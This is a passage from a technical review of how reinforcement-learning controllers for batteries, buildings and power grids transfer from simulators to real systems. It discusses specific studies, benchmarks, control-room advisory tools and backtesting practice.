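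Researchers can compute all three measures of the gap by testing in a second simulator, even the distance from the real optimum, which the owner of a real plant can seldom know. They can approximate the optimum by giving an MPC controller the second simulator's exact equations or by training another policy in that simulator.

### A battery that ages

Neves, Čović and Cremer (2025), in *Learning to control a battery through reinforcement*, study a policy whose training ignored battery ageing. They simulate a 7 kWh home battery with hourly Portuguese prices from July 2023. A deep Q-learning agent chooses each hour among 11 amounts of energy to charge or discharge. A run ends when the battery can hold only 80% of its original capacity. They compare three scenarios:

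1. An agent trains and trades with a battery whose capacity never falls.
2. The researchers take the list of actions from scenario 1 and apply it to a battery that ages.
3. A new agent trains on the ageing battery and observes its remaining capacity.

The table gives the averages of ten runs, with lifetime profit in thousands of cents. The researchers rescaled the prices, so the profits are meaningful only relative to each other.

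| Scenario | Profit before correction | Profit after correction | Days traded after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant capacity | 87.0 | 36.7 | 3,423 |
| Same actions, ageing battery | 82.4 | 32.1 | 3,423 |
| Agent trained on the ageing battery | 83.5 | 35.2 | 4,110 |

The paper's main result is that ignoring ageing costs 13% of the profit, up from 5% before the researchers corrected for changes in stored energy. The first agent ended 99.4% of days with a different charge from the one it started with, so they calculated the trade in the last hour that would restore the starting level. This correction removes 58% of the profit in scenario 1, so much of the original profit probably came from energy that the agent sold without paying to replace it.

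Ageing lowers the score because the old plan no longer fits the battery. On one day near the end of the battery's life, the fixed list of actions calls for charging from about 55% to 70% at 2 pm, but the battery can now reach only 64%, which leaves less to sell later. The 13% drop in score is for this fixed list, and a live policy's drop could differ. It might be smaller, because the policy would read the actual charge every hour, or larger, because the reading for remaining capacity stayed at 100% throughout its training.

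The direction of that drop is credible despite large variation between runs, because scenarios 1 and 2 use the same actions. The evidence that training on the ageing battery raises profit is weaker. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the profit difference of 3.1 between scenarios 2 and 3 is only about one standard error, while the extra 687 days of battery life are nearly four standard errors. The agent that observed ageing earned less per day (8.6 cents against 9.4) but more in total because it traded for longer, so an owner who discounts income ten years away might prefer the other agent.

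### A finer simulation of the same building

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, change the simulator's time step between training and testing. They model a single-storey, five-zone building of 464 m² in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. The policy sets the heating and cooling temperatures, and its reward penalises electricity use and discomfort. The simulator advances in one-hour steps during training and quarter-hour steps during the test. In the test, they repeat each action four times so that the policy still decides once an hour.

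An ordinary reinforcement learning policy scores 8.5% lower in the finer simulator, averaged over six kinds of weather, while the rule-based controller's score hardly drops. This matches the prediction in the background section. The learned policy still outscores the rule-based controller in the finer simulator, but by a smaller margin.

The 8.5% is better understood as the loss from using a coarser time step than as an estimate of the loss in a real building. Jang and colleagues treat the finer simulator as a surrogate for the real world, but both versions model the same building with the same physics program, and a real building would differ in much more than the time step.

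### New seasons, new drivers and more wind

A policy can also fail because conditions change after training. *SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides five simulated energy tasks and tests such changes in four of them. For each of the four, the researchers train some agents under the original conditions and others under the new ones, then test both groups under the new conditions. The comparison measures how much worse the first group performs.

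| Task | Original conditions | New conditions | Agents trained under the original conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging electric cars | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Generally slightly worse |
| Scheduling data-centre jobs | Grid emissions of May 2019 | Grid emissions of May 2021 | About equal |
| Running a gas-fired plant for power and steam | No wind power | 300 MW of wind power | Better |
| Heating and cooling a building | Summer 2004 | Winter 2003 | Much worse |

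The car-charging result shows that a large change in the data need not cause a large loss in performance. The pandemic changed when drivers arrived and left. Charging sessions at Caltech in summer 2021 had an average log-likelihood of 0.4 under a statistical model of arrivals in summer 2019, compared with 5.5 under a model fitted to summer 2021. Yet the policies from 2019 performed only slightly worse. This may be partly because most of the learning algorithms did no better than random actions on this task, so their performance had little room to fall.

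In the gas plant, agents trained with wind power did worse in a system with wind power than agents trained without it. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the more variable conditions were harder to learn in. A policy trained under the test conditions may therefore be far from optimal, so a small difference between it and a policy trained under other conditions does not prove that the second policy transferred well. It helps to compare both with a model-based controller. Where the researchers could run model predictive control (MPC), it tended to perform more consistently than most of the learned policies.

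In SustainGym's fifth task, which is the closest to this report's running example, an 80 MWh battery bids into a simulated market with 33 generators. Yeh and colleagues report no shift test for this task. The simulator can switch between summer and winter demand, but they acknowledge that real markets also change when companies build or retire power stations and when storms take transmission lines out of service.

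They distinguish all these shifts from the sim-to-real gap, because a perfect simulator of 2019 would still be out of date in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey whose examples include the control of particle accelerators, however, counts both model error and drift as sources of the gap. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because an engineer can measure a battery's efficiency today and correct the simulator, but cannot measure next year's wind power.

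### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which the theory section introduced. If $p$ is the distribution from which the designer draws a version $m$ of the simulator, and $J_m(\pi)$ is the policy's return in that version, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\left[J_m(\pi)\right].$$

The resulting policy performs best on average across the versions but may not be the best in any one of them. The method assumes that the real system resembles one of the versions the designer included in $p$. If $p$ is too narrow, the policy overfits, and if it is too wide, training also optimizes the policy for buildings or weather that do not exist.

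Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, adjust $p$ during training. Their simulator describes a heated zone with 25 parameters, including insulation, heat storage and the heat pump's characteristics. The policy changes the thermostat's setting and has a memory, so it can infer from past temperatures what kind of zone it is heating. Training alternates between two steps:

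1. The policy trains on zones drawn from the current distribution.
2. The algorithm collects candidate zones and scores them. A candidate scores higher if the current policy already does well in it, if it is physically plausible and if the current distribution rarely produces it. The algorithm then shifts the distribution towards the candidates with high scores.

The range of zones thus grows from those the policy can handle. The distribution also captures correlations between parameters, so it can avoid combinations such as a small heat pump in a large uninsulated hall.

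Boitel and Zhang report a combined penalty for energy, discomfort and equipment strain. The table converts their percentages to an index that equals 100 for a fixed thermostat setting in each column.

| Controller | Standard zone | One changed zone | Building with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learned policy, no randomisation | 27 | 82 | |
| Learned policy, randomised | 30 | 40 | 32 |
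| MPC | | 27 | 28 |

Randomisation makes the policy 8.7% more expensive in the standard zone and 51.4% cheaper in the changed zone. If the fixed setting costs the same in both zones, an owner who sees more than about a 5% chance of having the changed zone is better off with the randomised policy. That estimate depends on a single changed zone, and a milder change would favour randomisation less.

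MPC has the exact model of the changed zone, so its cost is close to the optimum. The randomised policy costs 46.6% more than MPC. In a real building, MPC would have to use a fitted model and would do somewhat worse than in the table. In the building with three zones, the randomised policy costs only 14.5% more than MPC, which Boitel and Zhang take as a sign of robustness. But they run a separate MPC controller for each zone, although heat flows between the zones, so the gap may be smaller partly because the MPC baseline is weaker. They leave tests in real buildings to future work.

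Jang and colleagues gained much less from randomisation. They varied the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine, drawing each independently from a fixed range. In normal weather, the policy trained with randomisation beat rule-based control by 9%, but the policy trained without it did better by a further 8%. In extreme weather, which randomisation was meant to prepare it for, the randomised policy did about as well as rule-based control.

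In the finer simulator, the randomised policy's score dropped by about 7%, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary policy. The ordinary policy still scored higher, so a designer who compared only the drops would choose the lower-scoring policy. Jang and colleagues suspect that many of the random weather patterns were too unrealistic for the policy to learn anything useful from them. The two studies also varied different things. The policy in the EnergyPlus building could observe the weather directly, whereas Boitel and Zhang's policy had to infer the properties of its zone, which a policy trained on a single zone had never had to learn to do.

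Some evidence comes from real machines, though not from energy systems. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two groups that varied magnet strengths, beam properties or noise in simulation, then ran their policies on real accelerators with little or no further training.

### Choosing hard training environments

Random sampling wastes training time on simulator versions that the policy has already mastered or learns nothing from. Prioritised level replay stores the versions it has tried and more often replays those where the agent's prediction of its own return was most wrong. It also replays versions where this error has not been measured recently. The designer must be able to reconfigure the simulator at the start of each run, and the method still finds new versions by random sampling.

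In the building study, a variant of this method that learns only from the replayed versions did no better than plain randomisation in normal weather. In extreme weather, it beat randomisation and the rules but not the ordinary policy. Because it replayed randomly drawn weather, it could have concentrated on patterns that were hard because they were unrealistic.

Jang and colleagues' own method, ActivePLR, searches for new weather instead of drawing it at random. It first estimates how uncertain the agent is about the return it will get. To do so, it switches off random parts of the neural network, repeats the prediction and measures how much the answers vary. It then adjusts the weather parameters $\phi$ in small steps to increase

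$$U(\phi) - \lambda \lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert,$$

where $U$ is the agent's uncertainty, $\phi_0$ is normal weather and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Fixed limits on each parameter exclude impossible values. The agent trains in the resulting weather, and the method stores it for possible replay.

ActivePLR's score dropped by only 3.1% in the finer simulator. Unlike randomisation, it also improved the result in normal weather, beating the ordinary policy by 9% and the rules by 24%. Across all six kinds of weather, it beat the ordinary policy by 3%, so it gained less in extreme weather than in the weather the ordinary policy had trained on. Together with a version that never replays old weather, it reduced the number of days with uncomfortable conditions by 15%.

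The method requires a designer who knows which parameters may change, can vary them continuously and can set sensible limits. Each training and evaluation run in the search took 12 hours. Jang and colleagues had to leave out a rival method that resets the simulator at every step, because three million resets at about three seconds each would have taken 104 days.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Bley and Peric, 2025) also found an advantage for replay over plain randomisation. Bley and Peric trained policies in a model house and deployed them in a house with different heat storage, heat pump, solar panels and insulation. The policies eventually beat a rule-based controller on cost and comfort, and the one trained with prioritised replay reduced electricity costs the most. But costs rose significantly under every learned policy during its first winter in the new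 house. An average over several years would hide this increase, but the household would still have to pay for it at the start.

### A classifier and a sensor filter

Designers can use data from the target system to discourage a policy from relying on the parts of the simulator that are wrong. *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) applies this approach to a small grid with solar panels, a load and a battery. The training simulator leaves out battery losses, and the charge sensor adds noise and a constant bias.

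Their first component is a domain classifier, a program that learns to distinguish transitions in the simulator from transitions in the target system. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. If $q$ is the estimated probability that a transition came from the target system, a simple way to use it is to change the reward to

$$\tilde r = r + \lambda \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

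With equal numbers of examples from both systems, the logarithm measures how much more likely the transition is in reality than in the simulator. It is negative for transitions that are common in the simulator but rare in reality, so the policy learns to avoid the actions that lead to them.

Suppose a simulated battery has no losses, so buying 5 MWh raises its stored energy by 5 MWh, while the same purchase raises the real battery's stored energy by 4.75 MWh. In both systems, the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.25 MWh. The average penalty is then $0.5\lambda$. For a purchase of 1 MWh, the discrepancy is only 0.05 MWh and the penalty is $0.02\lambda$. The policy therefore learns to charge in small amounts, although the real loss per MWh is the same for both purchases. The penalty depends on how easily the classifier can detect the error, which may have little relation to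 the error's financial cost.

If the real battery were better than the simulated one, the classifier would detect that difference too and discourage charging, even though the policy should charge more. The method doesn't need a model of the real system, but it can make a policy miss profitable trades, and it needs real transitions for comparison. Records from an old controller may contain few examples of the actions the new policy would take.

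The second component is a neural network that estimates the true values from recent sensor readings before the policy acts on them. Cubides-Herrera and colleagues train it on data from scheduled operation, so it relies on the sensor continuing to make the same errors. Removing a constant bias also requires independent information. If a sensor always reads 5% too high, its readings are consistent with each other, and the error can be detected only when the true value is known from another source, such as when the battery is known to be full.

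Across ten random seeds, the combined method achieved energy cost savings of up to 2.6% when the target battery's efficiency was 80%, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%. Typical savings will be smaller. The savings were largest at 65%, perhaps because a policy trained without losses makes few bad trades when losses are small, while at 50% few good trades remain. If these are round-trip efficiencies, the selling price has to exceed the buying price by 25%, 54% and 100% respectively for a trade to break even. The running example's battery has a round-trip efficiency of about 90%, so the most relevant case is 80%, where the benefit was small.

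### Fitting and fine-tuning on real data

Engineers can also use real measurements to correct the simulator, which is called system identification. If a battery takes in 10 MWh and delivers 8.65 MWh, and charging and discharging are equally efficient, each is 93% efficient. The designer enters that value and retrains the policy. This doesn't lower average performance if the model has the right form, but the measurements take time. The correction doesn't help if the real efficiency depends on temperature and the model omits temperature.

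Fine-tuning continues the policy's training on a small amount of real experience, without changing the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* recommends it where real data are expensive but obtainable. Fine-tuning assumes that the policy is already good enough to run safely while it learns, and that conditions will stay the same long enough for the learning to be useful. The poor first winter in Bley and Peric's study suggests how badly a policy can perform early on. Further training may also fail to help. In SustainGym's gas plant, agents that trained in the windy system did worse in that system than agents that had not.

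A group at Berkeley has worked on reducing the amount of real experience a policy needs for demand response, in which consumers shift their electricity use in reaction to prices or other signals. Data accumulate slowly in an office because every training example requires people to respond to a price. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Energy Pricing in Office Demand Response* (Jang, Spangher and colleagues, 2021) examines whether training on existing data first can reduce the cost of learning in a proposed office experiment.

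A Berkeley thesis, *Developing and Deploying Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Techniques with Applications in Energy Systems*, collects this and related methods. It uses two simulators, one that sets prices for a group of buildings and one that models how office workers respond to prices. The thesis identifies six obstacles between simulation and reality: the need for large amounts of data, unsafe actions, policies that get stuck in poor solutions, deliberate attacks, privacy together with transfer to new sites, and the data used to tune the algorithm's settings.

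Several of the paper's remedies extend the ones above. To help policies that get stuck, the paper combines domain randomisation with meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to a new environment. For safety, it adds a planning model called "guardrails" and finds that cautious decisions based on a range of predicted outcomes can help learning. Both remedies still depend on a model that predicts how office workers will react, which may be harder than predicting how a battery will behave.

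Despite its title, the thesis describes a plan for deployment but reports no results from a deployed pricing policy. It also describes software for connecting the policy to the real world and two earlier experiments in the same office. One compared two ways of displaying energy use, and the other measured whether energy savings persisted after the experiment ended. Both experiments provide evidence about the people who would receive the prices. Spangher and Spanos outline the planned trial in *Prospective Experiment for Reinforcement Learning on Demand Response*. An agent would convert grid prices into prices in "points" that workers spend on energy each hour.

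### Errors that both simulators share

Using two simulators lets researchers isolate the cause of a loss in performance. In the Delft battery study, the first two scenarios have the same prices and actions and differ only in ageing, so ageing must explain the loss. In a real home, the household's habits, the tariff and the weather would also have changed over nine years, and nobody could have said how much of a 13% loss came from the battery's ageing.

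But comparing two simulators doesn't reveal an error that they share. In the Delft study, for example, the profit formula as printed multiplies the price by the energy that enters or leaves the battery's store, whereas an owner pays for the energy that passes through the meter. Conversion losses therefore don't reduce profit in any of the three scenarios. For the battery in the running example, which buys 10 MWh at €40 and sells at €120, this formula would give a profit of €760 instead of €683, an overstatement of 11%, which is almost as large as the effect the study was designed to measure.

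Prices are another shared assumption. Neves and colleagues use a single month of prices, from July, and repeat it more than a hundred times over runs that last more than nine years. The study therefore cannot detect weaknesses that would appear only in winter or after the market changes.

Yeh and colleagues list similar omissions in SustainGym. The car-charging simulator has no power cuts or communication failures. The number of people in each room of the simulated building stays constant, and the generators in the battery's market can change their output at any speed. Both the original and changed versions of a task leave out these real-world conditions, so a policy that cannot cope with them scores the same as one that can.

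Researchers can reduce this problem by having a different team build the second simulator, or by using a different physics program, since two independent models are less likely to omit the same things. They can also change several things at once, because errors may interact. For example, a biased charge sensor does more harm on an old battery, which has less capacity to spare. Even then, the test covers only what someone has put into one of the models, so a valve that sticks on cold mornings will not affect the result unless someone already knows about it.

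## Tests on grid operators' models and in control rooms

A grid operator's own model is a harder test for a learned policy than a second simulator built by the policy's developers, because other people built it for a different purpose, to find out whether their grid would survive a fault. But a test on that model is still not a trial on a live grid. Unlike the battery trader, the policies in this section work for the system operator and have to keep voltages and power flows within limits.

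### What a grid agent controls

Voltage varies across a grid, and operators try to keep it close to its nominal value at every bus, a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. One way is to change the voltage settings of the generators. Human operators take many such actions by following tables that engineers prepare in advance from simulations of the worst cases they expect. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy that sets five generators at once, for example to 1.05, 1.025, 1, 0.95 and 0.975 times the nominal voltage. The policy succeeds when the voltage at every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal.

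Other agents relieve overloaded lines. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks developed with grid operators, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The agent can tell power stations to produce more or less, which costs money because it disrupts the owners' plans. Or it can change the grid's topology, meaning how its parts connect, by switching a line off or splitting a bus. A substation in these tasks has two busbars, and moving some lines, generators or loads from one to the other sends the power along different routes. Changing the topology costs almost nothing because it only takes a remote-controlled switch.

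Choosing a topology is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with seven connected elements and two busbars allows $2^7 = 128$ assignments, or 64 if mirror images count as one. RL2Grid's formula excludes nine of these, leaving 55 actions. Each further element roughly doubles the number, and a single substation in the larger test grids has more than 65,000 configurations. Operators cannot simulate them all while a line is overheating. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they often rely on experience instead.

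Before trusting such a policy, an operator would ask whether it still works if the grid model contains wrong values, if lines are out of service, or if an outage occurs that was not part of its training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from these questions in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*.

The wrong numbers in their study are impedances, which determine how far the voltage falls along a line and how power divides between parallel routes. Suppose the voltage along a real line falls by 5% of nominal, but the model's impedance is 20% too low and gives a fall of 4%. If a policy sets the generator voltage at one end to 0.995 of nominal, the simulated voltage at the other end is 0.955, which is within limits, but the real voltage is 0.945, which is too low.

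Losing any line changes the routes that power takes, so settings that worked before an outage may no longer work. Operators must plan for the loss of any single component (the N-1 requirement) and for some simultaneous losses of two (N-2).

### The ISO New England study

Several of Shi's co-authors work for ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern US states and helped fund the study. The study used three grid models.

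| Grid model | Size | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 14-bus, a standard benchmark | 14 buses | Line impedances |
| Illinois 200-bus, a synthetic grid | 200 buses | Line impedances |
| ISO New England | About 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches | Outages |

The operator's full model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 circuit breakers. Shi and colleagues reduced it by merging buses that only breakers separate.

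For the impedance test, they trained policies on four versions of each of the two smaller grids:

1. The exact grid.
2. A grid with an 8% impedance error on one line.
3. A grid with a 20% impedance error on one line.
4. A grid with a random error of up to 20% in either direction on every line.

The researchers then tested all the policies on the exact grid. Each policy had the same neural network and training settings. They repeated the experiment with different random seeds, using 10,000 simulated cases for training and 5,000 for testing.

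Policies trained on an incorrect grid model still came close to the best possible score. On the 200-bus grid, they typically corrected all the voltages with a single round of new settings, and the 14-bus results were similar. The study did not compare the policies with an existing controller, so its results don't show whether they would improve on current practice.

The "real world" in this experiment is an accurate model, so no policy acted on a live grid, although Shi and colleagues conclude that the results prove the policies suitable for managing one. Errors of up to 20% in one of the grid's basic parameters did little harm, which is evidence against the claim that policies from faulty simulators generally fail. Cubides-Herrera and colleagues make such a claim at the start of their paper on batteries and sensor errors, where they state that controllers trained in ideal simulators fail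 on real networks.

The task itself probably explains part of this tolerance. The target is a range of voltages, so a policy that aims for the middle can be off by several percent without penalty. The task also ends as soon as the voltages are back within limits, so a model error has little time to accumulate, unlike in the long-horizon cases from the theory section. If the first settings miss the range, the policy receives the new voltages and can try again, though its score will be lower.

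Power losses were more sensitive to the wrong impedances. Shi and colleagues trained more policies with a penalty for energy lost in the grid, then compared their losses with those of a policy trained on the exact grid. They plot the additional losses over the test cases but do not give their size in the text. They conclude that model errors may affect loss minimisation but do not seriously compromise the policies.

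This difference is what one would expect, because losses have a single best setting instead of an acceptable range. Near the best setting $v^*$ of one generator, the losses are roughly

$$L(v) \approx L(v^*) + k\,(v - v^*)^2,$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. If a model error shifts the learned setting by $\delta$, the grid loses an extra $k\delta^2$. Any shift costs something, but halving it cuts the extra loss to a quarter. An operator who only wants safe voltages can therefore accept a rougher model than one who wants to save energy.

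### Ten unfamiliar outages

Shi and colleagues then tested whether a policy works during line outages. On the 200-bus grid, they disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines at random, one at a time. On the New England model, they trained a policy with 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten outages not used in training, with 5,000 combinations of load and generation. The policy corrected the voltages in one round in every case.

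This is the study's best evidence that a policy can handle a situation missing from its training, and it comes from the most realistic of the three models. But ten outages are a small sample for a grid with 3,400 branches, which can lose any one branch or any of about 5.8 million pairs. If the researchers had drawn the ten at random, a policy that fails on a quarter of all outages would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. They instead chose the outages for variety and difficulty, which makes the test harder but means this calculation doesn't apply. The 5,000 combinations show that the policy copes with different loads during those ten outages, but not how it would handle other outages.

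In the test on the New England model with the 20 familiar outages, some outages removed the voltage problem before the policy did anything, and each of these cases received a score of 500. An average over all cases therefore includes some in which the policy had nothing to correct.

Another experiment in the study concerns equipment wear, which a simulator can easily leave out. On the 200-bus grid, a policy controlled 17 tap changers, mechanical devices that adjust the voltage ratio of a transformer. The simulator applied no penalty for moving them, and one policy moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases and 16 of them in another 7,223. Shi and colleagues then added a bonus for each tap changer that did not move. In two further training runs, the bonus reduced the average number of moves from 16.0 to 11.0 and from 15.2 to 10.2. Policies trained with and without the bonus both fix the voltages,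 so a test that scored only voltage would not show that those trained without it wear out the equipment faster.

### Running a grid for a month

Correcting a single voltage problem is much easier than keeping a grid running for weeks. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of the grid operators RTE (France), 50Hertz (Germany) and National Grid ESO (Britain), test policies by having them run a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps. The run ends early if the grid cannot meet demand or part of it becomes disconnected. The survival rate is the share of the month that the policy completes.

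The table gives survival rates for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The two middle columns are for topology changes with the smallest action set, which has 50 actions. The third column shows the better result from adding one of two rules based on what operators do: leave the grid alone while all lines are below 95% of capacity, or do that and also restore the original topology once a problem is over.

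| Grid | PPO, topology | PPO with an operator's rule | PPO, generation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 17% |
| 36 buses, maintenance and random outages | 6% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 4% | 28% | 25% |

Even the better version lasts about nine days on the 36-bus grid. The policies perform this poorly in the simulator they trained in, so their scores do not measure a sim-to-real gap. Marchesini and colleagues used general-purpose algorithms and limited each run to 48 hours, so specialised methods or longer training might do better.

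Even rare mistakes can make a policy fail a long task. A month has about 8,000 steps. If each step carried the same small risk of a fatal error, a policy would need a risk below about 1 in 11,500 per step to complete half of its months. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would complete only an eighth of the month on average. This helps to explain how Shi and colleagues can report nearly perfect policies on a 1,200-bus grid while policies in RL2Grid fail on a 36-bus grid. Shi and colleagues test their policy on one problem at a time, and each case ends when the policy has solved it.

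The operators' rules help partly because the policy has fewer chances to make a mistake. RL2Grid also includes versions that treat overloads or a loss of supply as constraints instead of penalties. An algorithm designed for such constraints did badly even on the 14-bus grid and violated the overload limit more severely than the algorithms without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect it had trouble learning the task at all.

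### What the grid simulators leave out

RL2Grid uses Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. RTE also used Grid2Op for the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which it started in 2019. Because RTE engineers helped write RL2Grid, its list of what Grid2Op lacks draws on unusually good knowledge of the simulator.

A policy trained in a simulator may rely on a bus split that real operators cannot carry out, because they cannot connect every element to every busbar and can connect only a limited number of components at a substation. Engineers also disagree about how often they can operate a switch without damaging it. RL2Grid limits how soon a policy can act on the same line again, but a policy that stays within that limit could still operate a real switch too often. Simulators also need a more accurate model of phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between parallel lines.

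The consequences of an overload also differ. In RL2Grid, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than two steps, or ten minutes. Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators make every effort to prevent overheating. In the simulator, a brief overload reduces the policy's reward but does not end the run, so a policy can learn to allow one when the flow is likely to fall before the line disconnects. The unconstrained policies did overload lines.

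Grid2Op also omits N-1 security, the requirement that a grid be able to survive the loss of any one component. It instead imitates faults with an "opponent" that disconnects a random line. Suppose a policy keeps the 118-bus grid in a state that would collapse if one particular line failed, and the opponent disconnects one of the 186 lines at random each day. The chance that it misses the critical line for 30 days is about 85%, so the policy would usually get a perfect survival score for the month, although an operator would not tolerate that state even for an hour. Marchesini and colleagues recommend checking every possible failure, or using an opponent that searches for the policy's weak points.

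The test grids in Grid2Op have at most 118 buses, compared with hundreds or thousands on a real transmission grid, and their demand and generation data are synthetic. Operators differ in whether they plan topology and generation together, and in how much control they have over batteries they do not own. The simulator does not distinguish between on-site and remote maintenance. A high score in Grid2Op is not evidence that a policy can handle any of these differences, though they do not prove that it would fail on a real grid.

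Schlegel and colleagues (2025) approach the same subject from general research on reinforcement learning. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe Schlegel's workshop paper as a power-grid application of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' list of real-world obstacles, which includes the strict safety limits mentioned in the background section. They also cite it when contrasting slow heating systems with faster power grids. Speed matters because a grid policy may have to act before anyone can check its inputs. Shi and colleagues varied the impedances, loads and outages, but they did not test the effect of wrong or missing voltage readings.

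A 2026 preprint, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, handles safety limits by checking actions while the policy runs instead of relying on the reward. It reports that the controller also worked on a large transmission grid it had not been trained on. However, if such a check uses a grid model to predict line flows, an error in that model can lead it to approve an unsafe action.

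### Grid Mind and State Grid Jiangsu

Grid Mind, presented in 2019 by Diao and colleagues at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, is an early design for using a learned policy in a control room. The State Grid Corporation of China funded the work. The policy trains on simulations and past events. When voltages leave the normal range, it proposes an action and gives the expected result, and a human operator verifies the proposal before it is carried out. The policy then continues to learn from the outcome.

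The paper tests only the policy, and only in simulation. Diao and colleagues generated 10,000 operating conditions for the 14-bus grid by varying each load between 80% and 120% of its usual value. In a second experiment, they also removed one of four lines at random in each case. They then ran a trained policy on 10,000 new cases with outages, and it corrected the voltages with a single action in nearly all of them. Training and testing used the same grid model, so these results show that the policy copes with new loads, but not whether it copes with errors in the model. The New England study, whose first author also worked on Grid Mind, tested the effect of such errors five years later.

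Around case 4,100 of the final test, the score dropped suddenly because the learning algorithm tried a random action, and the policy needed several more actions to repair the voltages. Diao and colleagues had set the rate of random actions to one in a thousand, which is low for training. At that rate, a policy that acted on a live grid every five minutes would still try a random command about every three and a half days, unless the operator stopped it.

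Diao and colleagues thank two employees of State Grid Jiangsu, a grid company in eastern China, for their ideas, but report no use of Grid Mind there. A claim that the system has controlled the Jiangsu grid therefore needs evidence from another source, including who approved the actions and who measured the results.

### Advice to operators

European projects have also focused on advice. In 2022, Viebahn et al. described reinforcement learning for decision support in power systems as a research niche without substantial deployment. TenneT has since adopted GridOptions, an AI-based tool that analyses congestion and recommends ways to relieve it. *HUGO* (2024), a paper on topology control, cites a conference paper that presents GridOptions as a tool for real-world day-ahead planning. But an AI-based tool does not necessarily use reinforcement learning, so the use of GridOptions is not in itself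 evidence that reinforcement learning policies transfer well.

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, uses reinforcement learning in its power grid platform, AINETUS. The platform combines learned agents with Grid2Op and a screen interface for operators, according to a presentation by AI4REALNET (2026). The agents recommend changes to topology or generation, and the operator decides. LF Energy, an organisation for open-source energy software that now hosts the platform, states that the agents are trained and validated in Grid2Op, so both steps are subject to the omissions that Marchesini and colleagues list. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is available to users worldwide, but this does not show that any control room uses it.

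The project's evaluation plan covers the operators as well as the agents. A summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Other programs simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the researchers assess the operators' workload, trust and experience with the interface. Trust is worth measuring because an operator who accepts every recommendation no longer catches errors, but measuring it does not show whether a recommended switching action would relieve the line on the real grid.

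The table separates the main pieces of evidence by what happened to the policy's actions and by who measured the result.

| Source | What happened to the actions | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Offline test on the training grid | The system's developers, with State Grid funding |
| Shi and colleagues | Offline test on accurate grid models | University researchers and ISO New England staff |
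| Marchesini and colleagues | Offline test in Grid2Op | The benchmark's developers, including operators' staff |
| AI4REALNET | Advice, with the decision left to a person | The project itself, under its own evaluation plan |

Live control, in which the policy's commands reach the equipment without anyone's approval, would be a much stricter test than any of these, but it appears to be uncommon. *Graph Reinforcement Learning in Power Grids* (2024), a survey of policies that represent the grid as a network, calls the approach primarily a proof of concept, and the 2026 preprint on safety shielding still describes deployment in real power systems as limited.

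Good results from an advisory trial do not show how the policy would perform alone, because the operator filters out some of its mistakes. Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are harmful. The operator rejects eight of the harmful ones and, out of caution, ten of the good ones. Of the 82 recommendations that take effect, two are harmful, or 2.4%, although the policy's error rate is 10%. A trial should therefore record the rejected recommendations too. Engineers can then estimate what each would have done, but they have to use the grid model again because nobody carried out those recommendations.

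## Backtests on past electricity prices

A backtest replays recorded prices and adds up what a policy would have earned. As the theory section showed, this can be an unbiased estimate of real profit if the battery is too small to move prices. In practice, errors often enter when researchers reconstruct what traders knew at the time. When a program replays the morning of 3 March 2023, it has the whole year's data in memory, including data that traders did not have that morning because it had not yet been published.

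### The steps of a sound backtest

1. Split the record by date. Train the policy on the earliest part, choose among its versions on a later part (the validation period), and keep the latest part for the test.
2. For every bidding deadline, work out which prices, forecasts and measurements a trader could already have seen, and give the policy only those.
3. Fix the bids at the deadline. Then settle them at the recorded prices under the market's own rules, and subtract fees, energy losses and battery wear.
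4. Choose the inputs, algorithm and settings on the validation period and report the profit from the test period, because the best of many versions owes part of its validation score to luck.
5. Run three other controllers on the same days with the same costs: a simple rule, MPC with forecasts that existed at the time, and an optimiser that knows all the prices in advance.

Comparing the learned policy with the rule and MPC shows whether the owner needs it. The optimiser with perfect foresight shows the most the owner could have earned in the period, so that no one mistakes high profits from a favourable year for evidence of a good policy.

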